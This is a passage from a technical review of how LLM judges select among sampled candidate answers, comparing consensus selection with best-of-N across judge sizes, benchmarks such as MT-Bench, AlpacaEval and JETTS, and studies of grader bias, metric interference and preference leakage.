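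A side experiment gives a rough estimate of how much of the gain comes from this signal. It tested two Llama-3.1 generators on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts on which GPT-4o compares each answer with one from GPT-4. Each generator read all 30 of its own candidates in a single prompt and picked the most consistent one, under instructions to ignore quality and correctness. This raised the win rate over greedy decoding by an average of 2.35 percentage points, compared with 4.85 points for consensus selection with Prometheus-2-7B. About half of the improvement therefore did not require a model to judge which answer was better. The other half could come from the judge's ability to recognise quality, but the generators may also have missed some of the agreement because they read 30 long answers at once.

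#### Smoothing by averaging

Averaging explains well why consensus beats best-of-N with the same judge, but whether it also explains the effect of judge size is less clear. In the averaging model, a less noisy judge helps best-of-N more than consensus, yet the larger JudgeLM and Llama-3 judges helped consensus more. For averaging to explain this, the larger judges would have to make fewer of the shared errors that averaging can't remove. That is plausible for more capable judges, but no one measured it here.

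Two more runs could separate the effect of smoothing from the value of references. One would score each candidate 30 times without a reference and average the scores, which would test smoothing alone. The other would score each candidate once against a single random reference. Wu and colleagues left exploring their explanations further to future work.

#### Ties, and the result for Starling-RM

Prometheus-2 gives whole marks from 1 to 5, and the Llama-3 judges rated answers from 1 to 10, so quite a few of 30 similar candidates will share the top mark. These ties can greatly reduce the gain from selection even if the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose quality follows a bell curve and a judge correctly gives the ten best of 30 candidates a 5. A random pick from those ten is, on average, about 1.06 standard deviations above the mean, while the best candidate is 2.04 above it, so the judge achieves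 only about half of the possible gain. A larger judge that applies the same scale correctly would do no better. Consensus selection breaks most of these ties by averaging scores.

The best evidence on this point is an experiment that Wu and colleagues put in an appendix. They ran best-of-N with Starling-RM-7B, a reward model that gives each answer a continuous score and cannot use a reference:

| Selection with a judge of about 7 billion parameters | Judge calls per prompt | Average gain on MT-Bench |
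|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, Prometheus-2-7B | 30 | 0.13 |
| Consensus, Prometheus-2-7B | 900 | 0.28 |
| Best-of-N, Starling-RM-7B | 30 | 0.34 |

Starling-RM beat best-of-N with Prometheus-2-7B on all five generators and beat consensus with Prometheus-2-7B on three. Its average gain was also higher than best-of-N achieved with any of the six LLM judges, including Llama-3-70B. Only two consensus runs had a higher average gain, those with Prometheus-2-8x7B (0.39) and Llama-3-70B (0.41).

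This shows that best-of-N can work well even with a small judge. It doesn't settle whether ties were the problem. Starling-RM and Prometheus-2-7B have similar overall scores on RewardBench, a benchmark of how often a judge picks the better of two answers, but Starling-RM is much better on the chat questions. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest that Starling-RM may have succeeded because it suits MT-Bench better, or because its finer scores separate candidates that Prometheus would have rated equally.

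Some evidence also suggests that ties are not the main cause. Prometheus-2 has a coarser scale than the Llama-3 judges, yet it did better in best-of-N and was the only family that clearly gained from size there. But the number of different marks a judge actually uses matters more than the number available, and the published scores don't show how many were used. The training experiments by Zhang and colleagues indirectly support the explanation based on ties. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings from 0 to 10 usually trained a better generator than true-or-false verdicts did, although the ratings were less accurate. The support is only indirect because training uses the differences among all the candidates, while selection needs only the winner.

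A judge may need to be decent at scoring individual answers before making it larger improves best-of-N selection, which would explain most of these results. Prometheus-2 seems to have been good enough, and the other two families seem not to have been. With only three families, this explanation is a guess.

### How many candidates, and how varied

Wu and colleagues also varied the number of candidates, using Llama-2-70B as the generator and Prometheus-2-7B as the judge on AlpacaEval. Both methods improved with more candidates, then levelled off at around 20.

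In the bell-curve model, the gain from selection grows very slowly by that point, even if the judge has not reached its limit. Going from 20 candidates to 30 raises the expected maximum from 1.87 to 2.04 standard deviations, or about 9%. Consensus selection had improved this generator's win rate by 3.4 percentage points with 30 candidates, so the last ten would account for only about 0.3 of a point, too little to see on a graph of noisy win rates. In the more recent experiment by Zhang and colleagues, where judges had a list of criteria for each question, gains were still growing at 40 candidates.

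A larger judge might also move the plateau. Dorner and colleagues found a case where a 32-billion-parameter verifier overtook a 4-billion-parameter one only when there were many candidates. The Llama-2-70B curve covers only the small Prometheus judge, so it doesn't show whether this also happens in consensus selection.

The choice of temperature probably matters more for the size comparison. Selection kept improving up to a temperature of about 1.0, but the judge pairs were compared at 0.3, where the candidates vary less and leave less room for improvement. The benefit of 0.11 points could therefore be larger at a higher temperature, though it could also shrink if the larger judges' advantage lies in telling very similar answers apart.

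### Does the benefit fade for stronger generators?

The claim about future judges matters most if generators keep improving too. Wu and colleagues showed that a small judge can help a much larger generator. Even the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 judge raised the MT-Bench score of Llama-3-70B from 8.29 to 8.47 in consensus selection. But they think weak judges will probably stop being useful for very strong models and very complex tasks, and they call for research on where this happens.

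Their results show some signs of this, but not consistently. Averaged over all six judges, consensus selection gained about 0.36 points for the three Llama-2 generators and about 0.24 for the two Llama-3 ones, which scored higher to begin with. For the Llama-3 judges, the benefit of the larger version also falls steadily, from 0.26 with the weakest generator to 0.05 with the strongest. The other two judge families show no such trend.

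Part of the decline may come from the grading scale, since an average of 8.29 out of 10 leaves less room for improvement than an average of 5.72. AlpacaEval leaves more room, because even the strongest generator, using greedy decoding, won only 42.7% of its comparisons. On that benchmark, consensus selection with Prometheus-2-7B gained 3.3 points for both the weakest and the strongest generator. If a 7-billion-parameter judge stops helping strong generators on prompts of this kind, it must do so only with generators stronger than Llama-3-70B.

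The gains also depend on the kind of prompt. On AlpacaEval, consensus selection with Prometheus-2-7B helped most with technical writing, creative writing and recommendations, and less with coding and mathematical reasoning. Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning problems leave fewer good answers among the candidates, and that the judge may also have trouble recognising them. A stronger judge would recognise good answers more reliably but would not add any to the candidates.

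### What the three pairs can and can't establish

Three pairs of judges are a small sample for a rule about scale. The judges and generators all date from 2023 and 2024, and current models are far more capable. The comparison of judge sizes covers only MT-Bench, which has a tenth as many prompts as AlpacaEval. GPT-4o was the only grader, since the small human study didn't include the larger judges. The larger judge in each pair also agreed more closely with GPT-4o's scores, so some of the benefit could come from preferences it shares with GPT-4o.

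There is no oracle score either, nor the score of a random candidate. Without them, one can't tell whether the larger judges recovered a tenth of the headroom or most of it. (The greedy baseline is harmless here, because it cancels out when one subtracts the smaller judge's gain from the larger judge's.)

Size is also hard to separate from training. Consensus selection gained 0.31 points with JudgeLM-33B, hardly more than the 0.28 with Prometheus-2-7B, a model less than a quarter the size. In best-of-N, Prometheus-2-7B beat both JudgeLM-33B and Llama-3-70B. Comparisons within a model family isolate the effect of size better. But a new judge usually differs from its predecessor in training data and methods as well as size, so whether "newer and better" judges will help is a broader question than whether larger ones did.

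### Later experiments with other judges

In *M-Prometheus*, Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025), a team that includes several of the same researchers, studied training and size together, but only for best-of-N. They trained multilingual judges with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. To test whether the judges could improve another model's answers, they had Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct generate 30 candidates, again at a temperature of 0.3, for each of 500 prompts in French, Chinese and Hindi. Each judge then selected one candidate per prompt, with ties broken at random. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct graded the answers, and the researchers converted the grades into an expected win rate against the generator's own greedy answers, where 50% means no improvement.

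| Judge family | 3B | 7B | 14B or larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, prompted only | 54.3% | 55.9% | 54.6% |
| Prometheus 2, trained on English examples | – | 62.6% | 62.8% |
| M-Prometheus, trained on several languages | 63.0% | 66.4% | 64.4% |

Win rates didn't rise steadily with size in any of the families that have three sizes. The largest M-Prometheus judge did worse than the middle one in French and Chinese but better in Hindi. Like the Llama-3 judges in the earlier experiment, the Qwen judges are general-purpose models given only a prompt, and the largest did about as well as the smallest. Every specialist judge beat every Qwen judge, including a specialist with 3 billion parameters against a Qwen judge with 14 billion.

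The Prometheus 2 row is the closest thing to a replication, because it compares the same two judges as the earlier study. In that study, the larger judge almost doubled the gain from best-of-N on MT-Bench, which was the only clear best-of-N gain from judge size. With the new prompts and generator, the larger judge's win rate was only 0.2 percentage points higher overall. It was higher in French (61.6% against 57.9%) but lower in Hindi (74.9% against 78.2%). Both judges were trained only on English, which may be why the extra size didn't help.

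Pombal and colleagues also trained several judges from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on different data. Their win rates ranged from 59.7% to 68.7%, a difference of nine points, while the largest difference between two sizes in any row of the table is 3.3 points. The best of these 7-billion judges was trained partly on questions and answers written directly in three non-English languages, rather than translated from English, and it beat the 14-billion M-Prometheus by more than four points. For this generator, changing the judge's training data would have improved best-of-N selection more than doubling the judge's size.

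More recently, Zhang and colleagues compared two judges, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, in beam search on medical and scientific questions. In beam search, the generator writes an answer in stages, and at each stage the judge scores several partial answers and keeps the most promising ones. The final answers were better with the Qwen3 judge in all 12 combinations of generator, subject and search budget, by between 2.6 and 10 points. Favouritism by the grader is unlikely to explain this, because the grader, GPT-OSS-120B, belongs to the same family as the GPT-OSS-20B judge. The choice of judge therefore matters with newer models too, but these two judges come from different developers and differ in much more than size. With Llama-3.1-8B as the generator, a single direct answer to the science questions scored higher than beam search with either judge.

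No preprint from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the comparison of small and large LLM judges for consensus selection with current models. The main direct evidence is still the 14 wins out of 15, which come from one team and one benchmark.

More recent work on consensus selection has mostly explored other ways of comparing the candidates. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) also reports results on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, but it uses text similarity to choose the answers and Prometheus only to grade them. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026), in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, convert each answer into a simpler form, such as a label, a set or a graph, and combine the samples in that form. If the question is which ocean borders the USA, each answer becomes a set of oceans, and the final set includes every ocean that appears in at least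 half of the samples. The combined answer can differ from every candidate. This method uses no LLM judge, so a stronger judge would not affect it.

A judge can also decide how much each reference counts. Wu and colleagues had proposed a reward model that accepts references, which would join fine-grained scores to the benefits of averaging. Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues combine the two in another way, by letting a reward model weight the votes. In the simplest version of their method, the selected answer is

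$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C} \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j\, M(y, y_j), \qquad w_j \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{R(y_j)}{\beta}\right)$$

where M measures how similar two answers are, R is the reward model's score and β sets how much the scores matter. When β is very large, all the votes count equally and the formula gives ordinary consensus selection. When β is close to zero, the highest-scoring candidate has nearly all the weight, and if M checks for an exact match, the result is the same as best-of-N. The reward model scores each candidate only once, so a larger one would be much cheaper to use here than in a method that needs 900 comparisons.

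## Whether the gains hold up with human raters and unrelated graders

GPT-4o graded every answer in the comparison of small and large judges, so the answers that larger judges picked could have scored higher merely because those judges' biases are closer to GPT-4o's. For example, if a judge and GPT-4o both favour long, confident answers with numbered lists, the judge will pick such answers and GPT-4o will give them high marks, whether or not they are good.

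The bell-curve model shows how this works. The gain that a grader measures is proportional to the within-prompt correlation between its scores and the judge's. Suppose both respond to true quality and to one shared taste that has nothing to do with quality, and the rest of their errors are independent. Their scores then correlate at

$$\rho_{JG} = q_J\,q_G + t_J\,t_G$$

where q_J and q_G are the judge's and the grader's correlations with quality, and t_J and t_G are their correlations with the taste. Take a grader with 0.6 for quality and 0.3 for taste, and a small judge with 0.15 and 0.10 (all invented numbers). The two agree at 0.12. A larger judge could reach 0.144 by raising its correlation with quality to 0.19, or by raising its correlation with the taste to 0.18. The graded gain is 20% larger either way. The true gain over a random pick grows by 27% in the first case and not at all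 in the second.

### Agreement with GPT-4o, and a small human study

Wu and colleagues looked for this kind of bias by measuring how closely each judge agreed with GPT-4o. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote 30 answers to each opening question in MT-Bench, and GPT-4o scored every answer three times without a reference. The researchers ranked the answers by their average GPT-4o score and calculated the rank correlation between this ranking and the one from each judge's consensus scores. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

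| Judge family | Smaller judge | Larger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-2 (7B, 8x7B) | 0.119 | 0.136 |
| JudgeLM (7B, 33B) | 0.053 | 0.113 |
| Llama-3-Instruct (8B, 70B) | 0.116 | 0.144 |

They think the low values suggest that the judges are unlikely to be overly biased towards GPT-4o, but they note that stronger judges agree with GPT-4o more.

GPT-4o also measured the gain, which weakens this reading. A judge that agrees more with GPT-4o will tend, almost automatically, to select answers that GPT-4o scores higher. Across the six judges, the correlations in the table closely track the average gains from consensus selection (r is about 0.87). A low correlation limits how far a judge and GPT-4o can share preferences unrelated to quality, but it limits their agreement about quality just as much, so it doesn't separate the two.

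If recovery equals the within-prompt correlation, the figures imply that these judges recovered between 5% and 14% of the headroom, as GPT-4o would measure it. The estimate is rough, partly because noise in GPT-4o's own scores lowers the correlation.

Human raters are a better check. Wu and colleagues had four volunteers compare pairs of answers, shown in random order, using 60 AlpacaEval prompts for each comparison. For Llama-2-70B, consensus selection beat greedy decoding in 30.0% of cases and lost in 16.7%, while best-of-N won in 21.7% and lost in 18.3%. The rest were draws.

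In whole numbers, that is 18 wins against 10 for consensus and 13 against 11 for best-of-N. If consensus selection made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 10 would still turn up nearly one time in five. The volunteers also compared a 13-billion-parameter model trained on consensus-selected answers with the same model before that training, and the trained model won much more clearly, 28 to 6. So the judge's preferences seem to correspond to something people value. Wu and colleagues go further and say that the study rules out selections that score well on the benchmarks but are actually worse, but 60 prompts per comparison is limited evidence for such a strong claim.

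The study has no bearing on judge size, though, because Prometheus-2-7B made every selection.

### Professional translators as graders

Machine translation has better evidence from human raters, because researchers in that field have used consensus selection for much longer. The judge there is usually a *metric*, a program that scores a translation, often against a reference. Older metrics such as BLEU count the words and phrases two texts share. Neural metrics such as BLEURT and COMET are networks trained to predict human ratings.

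Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, were the first to use neural metrics for consensus selection. Their generator wrote 1,000 candidate translations of each news sentence. Professional translators then marked the errors in the selected translations, counting 5 points for a major error and 1 for most minor ones. The baseline was beam search, here the ordinary kind that looks for the most probable translation without any judge. These are the results from English into German:

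| Translation | Translators' error score (lower is better) | BLEURT v0.2 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a person | 0.39 | 75.6 | 31.5 |
| Beam search | 2.03 | 71.6 | 34.3 |
| Consensus with BLEU | 1.86 | 70.5 | 34.7 |
| Consensus with YiSi | 2.45 | 71.6 | 34.2 |
| Consensus with BLEURT v0.1 | 1.57 | 77.1 | 29.2 |
| Consensus with BLEURT v0.2 | 1.66 | 79.0 | 25.4 |

Selecting translations with either version of BLEURT cut the error score by roughly a fifth, a statistically significant improvement. Selecting with YiSi, which measures how similar words are in context and isn't trained on human ratings, made the translations worse. Professionals confirmed that the better judge selected better translations in this case.

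The two right-hand columns show that an automatic grader can badly misjudge the size of the gain. A grader related to the judge can report a gain that isn't real, and an unrelated one can miss a real gain. BLEURT v0.2 scored its own selections above the human translation, although the translators gave the selections about four times the human translation's error score. BLEU fell from 34.3 for beam search to 25.4 for BLEURT's selections, although the translators considered the selections better. The selections used less predictable wording, which BLEU penalises because it is based on shared words.

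The two BLEURT versions also provide a small test of whether upgrading a judge helps. Version 0.2 was trained on another year of human ratings and on synthetic examples meant to improve its scoring of very bad translations. By its own scores, the newer version selected better translations in both directions. By the translators' scores, it did better from German into English (0.27 against 0.30) and worse from English into German. The differences are small and may be noise.

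Freitag and colleagues also tried best-of-N with COMET-QE-20 and COMET-QE-21, the leading reference-free metrics in two recent metric evaluations, but professionals rated the results below beam search. On a scale from 0 to 6, they gave beam search 4.47 and consensus selection with BLEURT v0.2 4.67. Best-of-N got 4.05 with the 2020 metric and 3.44 with the 2021 one. Yet each metric scored its own selections above a human translation. Some of the selected translations had serious errors or were unrelated to the source sentence. Consensus selection would probably have rejected those, since they resembled none of the other candidates.

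Generator quality also mattered. With a weaker generator of 93 million parameters instead of 375 million, consensus selection raised the BLEURT score from 69.7 to 70.5 but lowered the professionals' rating from 4.31 to 3.55.

### Grading with a different metric

*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) found that selecting with one metric and grading with another is not enough to avoid inflated scores. A metric overrates translations selected using that metric, and also those selected using metrics that correlate with it.

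Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call the problem metric interference and extended the test to LLM judges. A 7-billion-parameter translation model wrote 20 candidates for each sentence, and different judges made consensus selections. One was Prometheus-2-7B, the small judge from the MT-Bench experiments. Another was InstructScore, an LLM judge for translation. The results are for Chinese into English, and higher is better in every column:

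| Translations selected by | Prometheus-2 score | InstructScore | COMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge (greedy) | 3.54 | −6.07 | 81.58 | 49.80 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 4.06 | −5.99 | 80.78 | 46.99 |
| InstructScore | 3.66 | −4.86 | 81.00 | 47.24 |
| COMET | 3.58 | −5.83 | 82.32 | 48.87 |

When Prometheus selected the translations, its own score rose by half a point, while COMET and chrF (which counts shared character sequences) both fell. More worryingly, each LLM judge also gave higher scores when the other had selected. A researcher who used one LLM judge to select and another to grade, as in the MT-Bench experiments, would have reported a gain for translations that scored below greedy decoding on both COMET and chrF. No one rated these translations by hand, so the metrics could be wrong, as BLEU was in the German experiment. Prometheus is also a general judge, and translation is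 outside its usual use.

Human ratings exist for a 2024 translation competition in which one entry, Tower-v2, used COMET for consensus selection. The organisers' preliminary ranking combined two other metrics, MetricX and CometKiwi, the latter related to COMET. Tower-v2 ranked first on automatic metrics in all 11 language pairs, but human raters did not rank it first in all of them.

The distortion comes from a minority of sentences. Pombal and colleagues compared greedy translations from a large and a small model, which no metric had selected. COMET and chrF agreed on which translation was better for over 70% of sentences. After COMET had selected the translations, agreement fell to about 63%, and for roughly a third of sentences the COMET score rose while the chrF score fell. An average over the whole test set can hide these disagreements.

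#### Whether ensembles fix it

Selecting translations with several metrics together seems to help. Kovacs and colleagues found that translations selected with an ensemble agreed better with human judgements than those selected with a single metric. A quirk in one metric has less effect on which translation is selected when the other metrics also count.

An ensemble of graders did much less. With the human ratings from the competition, Pombal and colleagues tested how well different graders compared Tower-v2 with the other entries. Their measure is 1 when a grader's verdicts, and its confidence in them, match those of the human raters:

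| Grader | All comparisons | Comparisons with the strongest systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, which made the selections | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| Ensemble of metrics without COMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| Corrected COMET (MintAdjust) | 0.828 | 0.685 |

The ensemble was no better than the metric used to select the outputs, as the averaging model predicts for graders with shared errors.

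MintAdjust, the researchers' own correction, uses translations that COMET did not select to learn how to predict a COMET score from the other metrics. It then replaces COMET's score for each selected translation with the predicted one. The benefit was slight in this comparison but larger with different inputs. When MintAdjust used only metrics that compare against a human reference and learned from many other systems' translations, it reached 0.866, compared with 0.834 for a plain ensemble of the same metrics. Much of the improvement thus came from choosing better graders.

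### Favouritism between related models

How large the effect is for LLM judges depends on how much their tastes overlap. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judges mark written answers from 39 models to 8,707 exam questions. The judges had no answer key. The models also answered the same questions as multiple choice, which gave the researchers each model's true accuracy and a measure of its similarity to each judge:

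$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here c_obs is how often two models would give the same answer, and c_exp is how often independent models with the same accuracies would do so. Without this adjustment, any two accurate models would look similar because both are usually right.

Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate (51% against 41% on multiple choice). With accuracy held constant, the correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the judges. This doesn't establish cause, which Goel and colleagues say would require making a model less similar without making it less capable.

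Their results on judge size are mixed. Larger judges showed less favouritism in two of the three families tested at several sizes. The correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.42 between the 7- and 72-billion-parameter Qwen judges, and from 0.65 to 0.45 between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 judges, but was 0.65 for both Gemma judges. In a separate analysis of 130 models, however, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. A larger judge may therefore be fairer to unfamiliar models but also make more of the same mistakes as a strong grader such as GPT-4o. Shared mistakes are the greater concern for selection, because all the candidates come from the same generator.

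In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) traced how preferences pass from one model to another through training data. GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another. The leakage score measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. If each judge gave its own student 60% of the wins and the other judge's student 40%, the average would be 50% and the score would be 20%.

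For GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral-7B students, the score fell as the judge became more distantly related to the writer of the training data:

| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The second row matters for the MT-Bench results. Wu and colleagues say that specialist judges like Prometheus and JudgeLM learn from evaluations written by stronger models. If an earlier GPT-4 wrote those evaluations, the judges learned some of their preferences from the grader's own model family. Li and colleagues tested models trained to write responses, rather than to judge them, so their percentages don't apply directly here.

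One pair of judges, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3, showed almost no leakage, with scores of −0.1% for Mistral students and 1.7% for Qwen students. Either neither judge favoured its own student, or the two may share the same preferences, since the score measures only differences between judges. Shared preferences would make GPT-4o a less independent grader in an experiment with Llama judges, though the judges in that experiment were earlier Llama models.

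Much of the effect seems to come from style. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their characteristic style, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair dropped from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was lowest on maths questions and usually higher on writing and programming. Candidates from one generator can also differ in style, so a judge and grader that favour the same style could agree on a winner for reasons unrelated to its content.

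Li and colleagues found that, on human-labelled comparisons, GPT-4 wrongly preferred its student more often than it wrongly preferred the other model, by 17.8 points. Telling GPT-4 to be fair didn't help, as the gap was then 18.3 points. Adjusting the scores with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3.

### What a clean test of judge size would require

The simplest controlled test would have a small and a large judge from the same model family, trained as similarly as possible, each select an answer from the same candidates. People would then say which of the two selected answers is better. Prompts on which both judges chose the same answer count as draws, so raters could skip them.

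The main obstacle to comparing the two judges with human raters is the number of prompts needed. In the human study by Wu and colleagues, consensus selection's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 13 percentage points. On MT-Bench, the larger judge's gain was about 40% greater than the smaller judge's, so human raters might favor the larger judge's selections by a margin of about 5 points. If half the comparisons are draws, an 80% chance of detecting that margin requires roughly 1,300 prompts. That is over twenty times as many as the study used per comparison, but a developer or a funded research group could easily afford it.

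Automatic graders could replace some of the human rating if people first checked them on a sample of the *selected* answers. Agreement with people on ordinary answers is not enough, because selection changes which answers are graded. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) comes close to a good design. It uses one metric, KIWI22, only for selection, grades with five others that use human references, and adds a human evaluation for English into Japanese. But one of the five graders, xCOMET, belongs to the same family as the selector.

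Using graders that vary in their similarity to the judges would also help. If the larger judge's advantage is real, it should persist with the least similar grader, provided that grader can recognise good answers. If the advantage shrinks steadily as similarity falls, it more likely comes from preferences the judge and grader share. Rewriting both answers in a common style before grading would test how much of the advantage comes from style.

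For maths and code, an answer key or a set of tests can replace the grader, so the gains can't come from a judge and grader preferring the same style.

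## Reranking experiments with judges of 7 to 70 billion parameters

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, ran a large test of this kind with a benchmark they call JETTS. Ten judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters chose among answers from eight generators, and on most of the datasets an answer key or a program did the grading:

| Domain | Dataset | Grader |
|---|---|---|
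| Maths | GSM8k, MATH (hardest level) | Answer key |
| Maths | CHAMP | GPT-4o, comparing the final answer with the correct one |
| Code | HumanEval+, MBPP+, BigCodeBench | Tests |
| Instruction following | IFEval | A program that checks whether the answer obeys the instructions |
| Instruction following | AlpacaEval | GPT-4 Turbo, comparing the answer with one of its own |

Four general-purpose generators (Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 32 and 72 billion) answered the prompts in every dataset. Two maths specialists and two code specialists, each with about 7 billion parameters, answered only those in their own domain, for a total of 44 combinations of dataset and generator. The judge's ten candidates for each prompt were the greedy answer and nine samples drawn at a temperature of 1.

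Most of the judges compared candidates in pairs. A judge saw every pair in both orders, which takes 90 calls for ten candidates. The candidate with the most wins became the output. If the two orders gave different winners, each candidate got half a point.

### Helpfulness and recovery

JETTS reports a score called normalised helpfulness:

$$h = \frac{Q_{\text{judge}} - Q_{\text{greedy}}}{Q_{\text{oracle}} - Q_{\text{greedy}}}$$

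A judge scores 1 if it matches the oracle and 0 if it does only as well as greedy decoding. A negative score means that keeping the greedy answer would have been better than using the judge. Recovery has the same form but uses a random pick as the baseline. If a judge has helpfulness h and a random pick has helpfulness h₀, the judge's recovery is (h − h₀)/(1 − h₀).

For example, Llama-3.1-8B's greedy answers on MATH were right 24.7% of the time, random candidates 22.0% and the oracle's picks 53.5%. The best judge's picks were right 36.7% of the time, which gives a helpfulness of 0.42 and a recovery of 47%.

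Helpfulness measures whether using a judge is better than using none, but it can exaggerate small differences. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 95.2% of GSM8k correctly with greedy decoding, and the oracle reached only 97.9%. A random pick scored 3.5 points below greedy decoding, which is enough to give it a helpfulness of −1.28. The overall scores below are plain averages over all 44 combinations, so a few combinations like this one affect them too much.

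### Results within judge families

| Judge | Helpfulness | Approximate recovery |
|---|---|---|
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 | 19% |
| SFR-Judge 12B | 0.013 | 17% |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 | 31% |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 | 19% |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 | 31% |
| Prometheus-2 7B | −0.107 | 7% |
| Prometheus-2 8x7B | −0.079 | 10% |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | 0.095 | 24% |
| Best reward model | 0.113 | 26% |
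| Random pick | −0.193 | 0% |

The recovery column converts the average scores, so it is only a rough guide. In both families that have an 8- and a 70-billion version, the larger judge raised helpfulness by about 0.14. The 12-billion SFR-Judge did slightly worse than the 8-billion one, but its developers built it from a Mistral model and the other two from Llama-3.1, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

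The best of three reward models, none larger than 27 billion parameters, beat one of the three 70-billion-parameter judges and came fairly close to the other two. A reward model also needs only ten calls per prompt, compared with 90 for a judge.

The 70-billion-parameter judges consistently outperformed the smaller ones. Across 44 combinations, the larger SFR-Judge beat the 8-billion version in 39, and the larger Skywork-Critic beat its smaller version in 43. These 82 wins are far from independent because the comparisons share prompts and candidates, but chance is not a plausible explanation. This is stronger evidence that judge size matters than the MT-Bench experiment, in which larger judges won 8 of 15 best-of-N comparisons graded by GPT-4o.

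Averages for each domain, with every judge comparing pairs, look like this:

| Judge | Maths | Code | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.13 | −0.12 | 0.16 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Prometheus-2 7B | −0.09 | −0.38 | 0.08 |
| Prometheus-2 8x7B | −0.08 | −0.30 | 0.09 |

The instruction-following column combines two very different datasets, AlpacaEval and IFEval. All the judges did well on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo is the grader, but most did no better than greedy decoding on IFEval. The 8-billion-parameter SFR-Judge, for example, scored 0.38 on AlpacaEval and −0.05 on IFEval. Some of the success on AlpacaEval may therefore come from preferences that the judges share with GPT-4 Turbo. A shared preference for longer responses doesn't fully explain the gains, since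 length-corrected win rates also rose.

However, the benefit of a *larger* judge doesn't seem to depend on a grader that favors similar outputs to the judge. On IFEval, increasing the judge's size from 8 to 70 billion parameters added about 0.15 in both families, compared with 0.08 on AlpacaEval.

### Size relative to the generator

Zhou and colleagues attribute the effect of size to the ratio of the judge's parameters to the generator's. They plotted helpfulness against this ratio for every pair of judge and generator, and fitted a line for each domain. In maths, helpfulness rose significantly with the ratio. In instruction following, it was positive at every ratio but rose only a little. In code, the line was flat and below zero, and they conclude that none of the judges could reliably improve code.

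Within model families, larger judges usually did better on code, despite the flat line. The 70-billion-parameter judges beat the 8-billion-parameter ones in 33 of 36 comparisons, and the average benefit was about 0.16, somewhat more than in maths. Skywork-Critic 70B beat greedy decoding in 15 of the 18 code combinations, so "not reliably" slightly understates that judge's performance.

The two results can both be true because the ratio also rises when the generator gets smaller. In code, the small generators' greedy answers were much better than their samples. A random pick had an average helpfulness of −0.28 with the three generators of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and −0.05 with the three larger ones. A judge therefore had to improve more on a random pick to reach zero when the generator was small, which would hide some of the benefit of a higher ratio. The maths generators show a similar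 gap, but there the judges improved on random picks by enough to overcome it. The line also pools judge families, and the large Prometheus judge did very badly on code. The comparison within families is more relevant to someone choosing a judge for a fixed generator.

#### A small judge for a large generator

When an 8-billion-parameter judge reranks outputs from a 70-billion-parameter generator, the judge-to-generator size ratio is about 0.1. At that ratio, helpfulness in maths was negative on average. Zhou and colleagues conclude that weak judges cannot guide strong generators in maths, although they can in instruction following.

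That average covers both decent and poor judges. With the two generators of about 70 billion parameters, the average helpfulness in maths was 0.06 for Skywork-Critic 8B and 0.03 for SFR-Judge 8B, but −0.08 for OffsetBias 8B and −0.11 for Prometheus-2 7B. The better small judges could be quite useful on a particular dataset. On MATH, SFR-Judge 8B raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B from 43.8% to 48.1%, and SFR-Judge 70B raised it to 51.8%. On CHAMP, reranking with any of the judges, including those with 70 billion parameters, gave Qwen2.5-72B worse results than greedy decoding.

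So a judge a tenth of the generator's size can help, but the benefit is small enough that a poor choice of judge or dataset can eliminate it.

### Comparing pairs or rating single answers

Several of the judges can also rate one answer at a time from 1 to 5, which takes 10 calls instead of 90. Ratings generally did worse. The judges were too lenient and often gave a 4 or 5 to a large share of the ten candidates, and the most lenient gave all ten the same high mark. With so many ties, the result could range from extremely poor to nearly perfect depending on which tied answer the tie-break picked.

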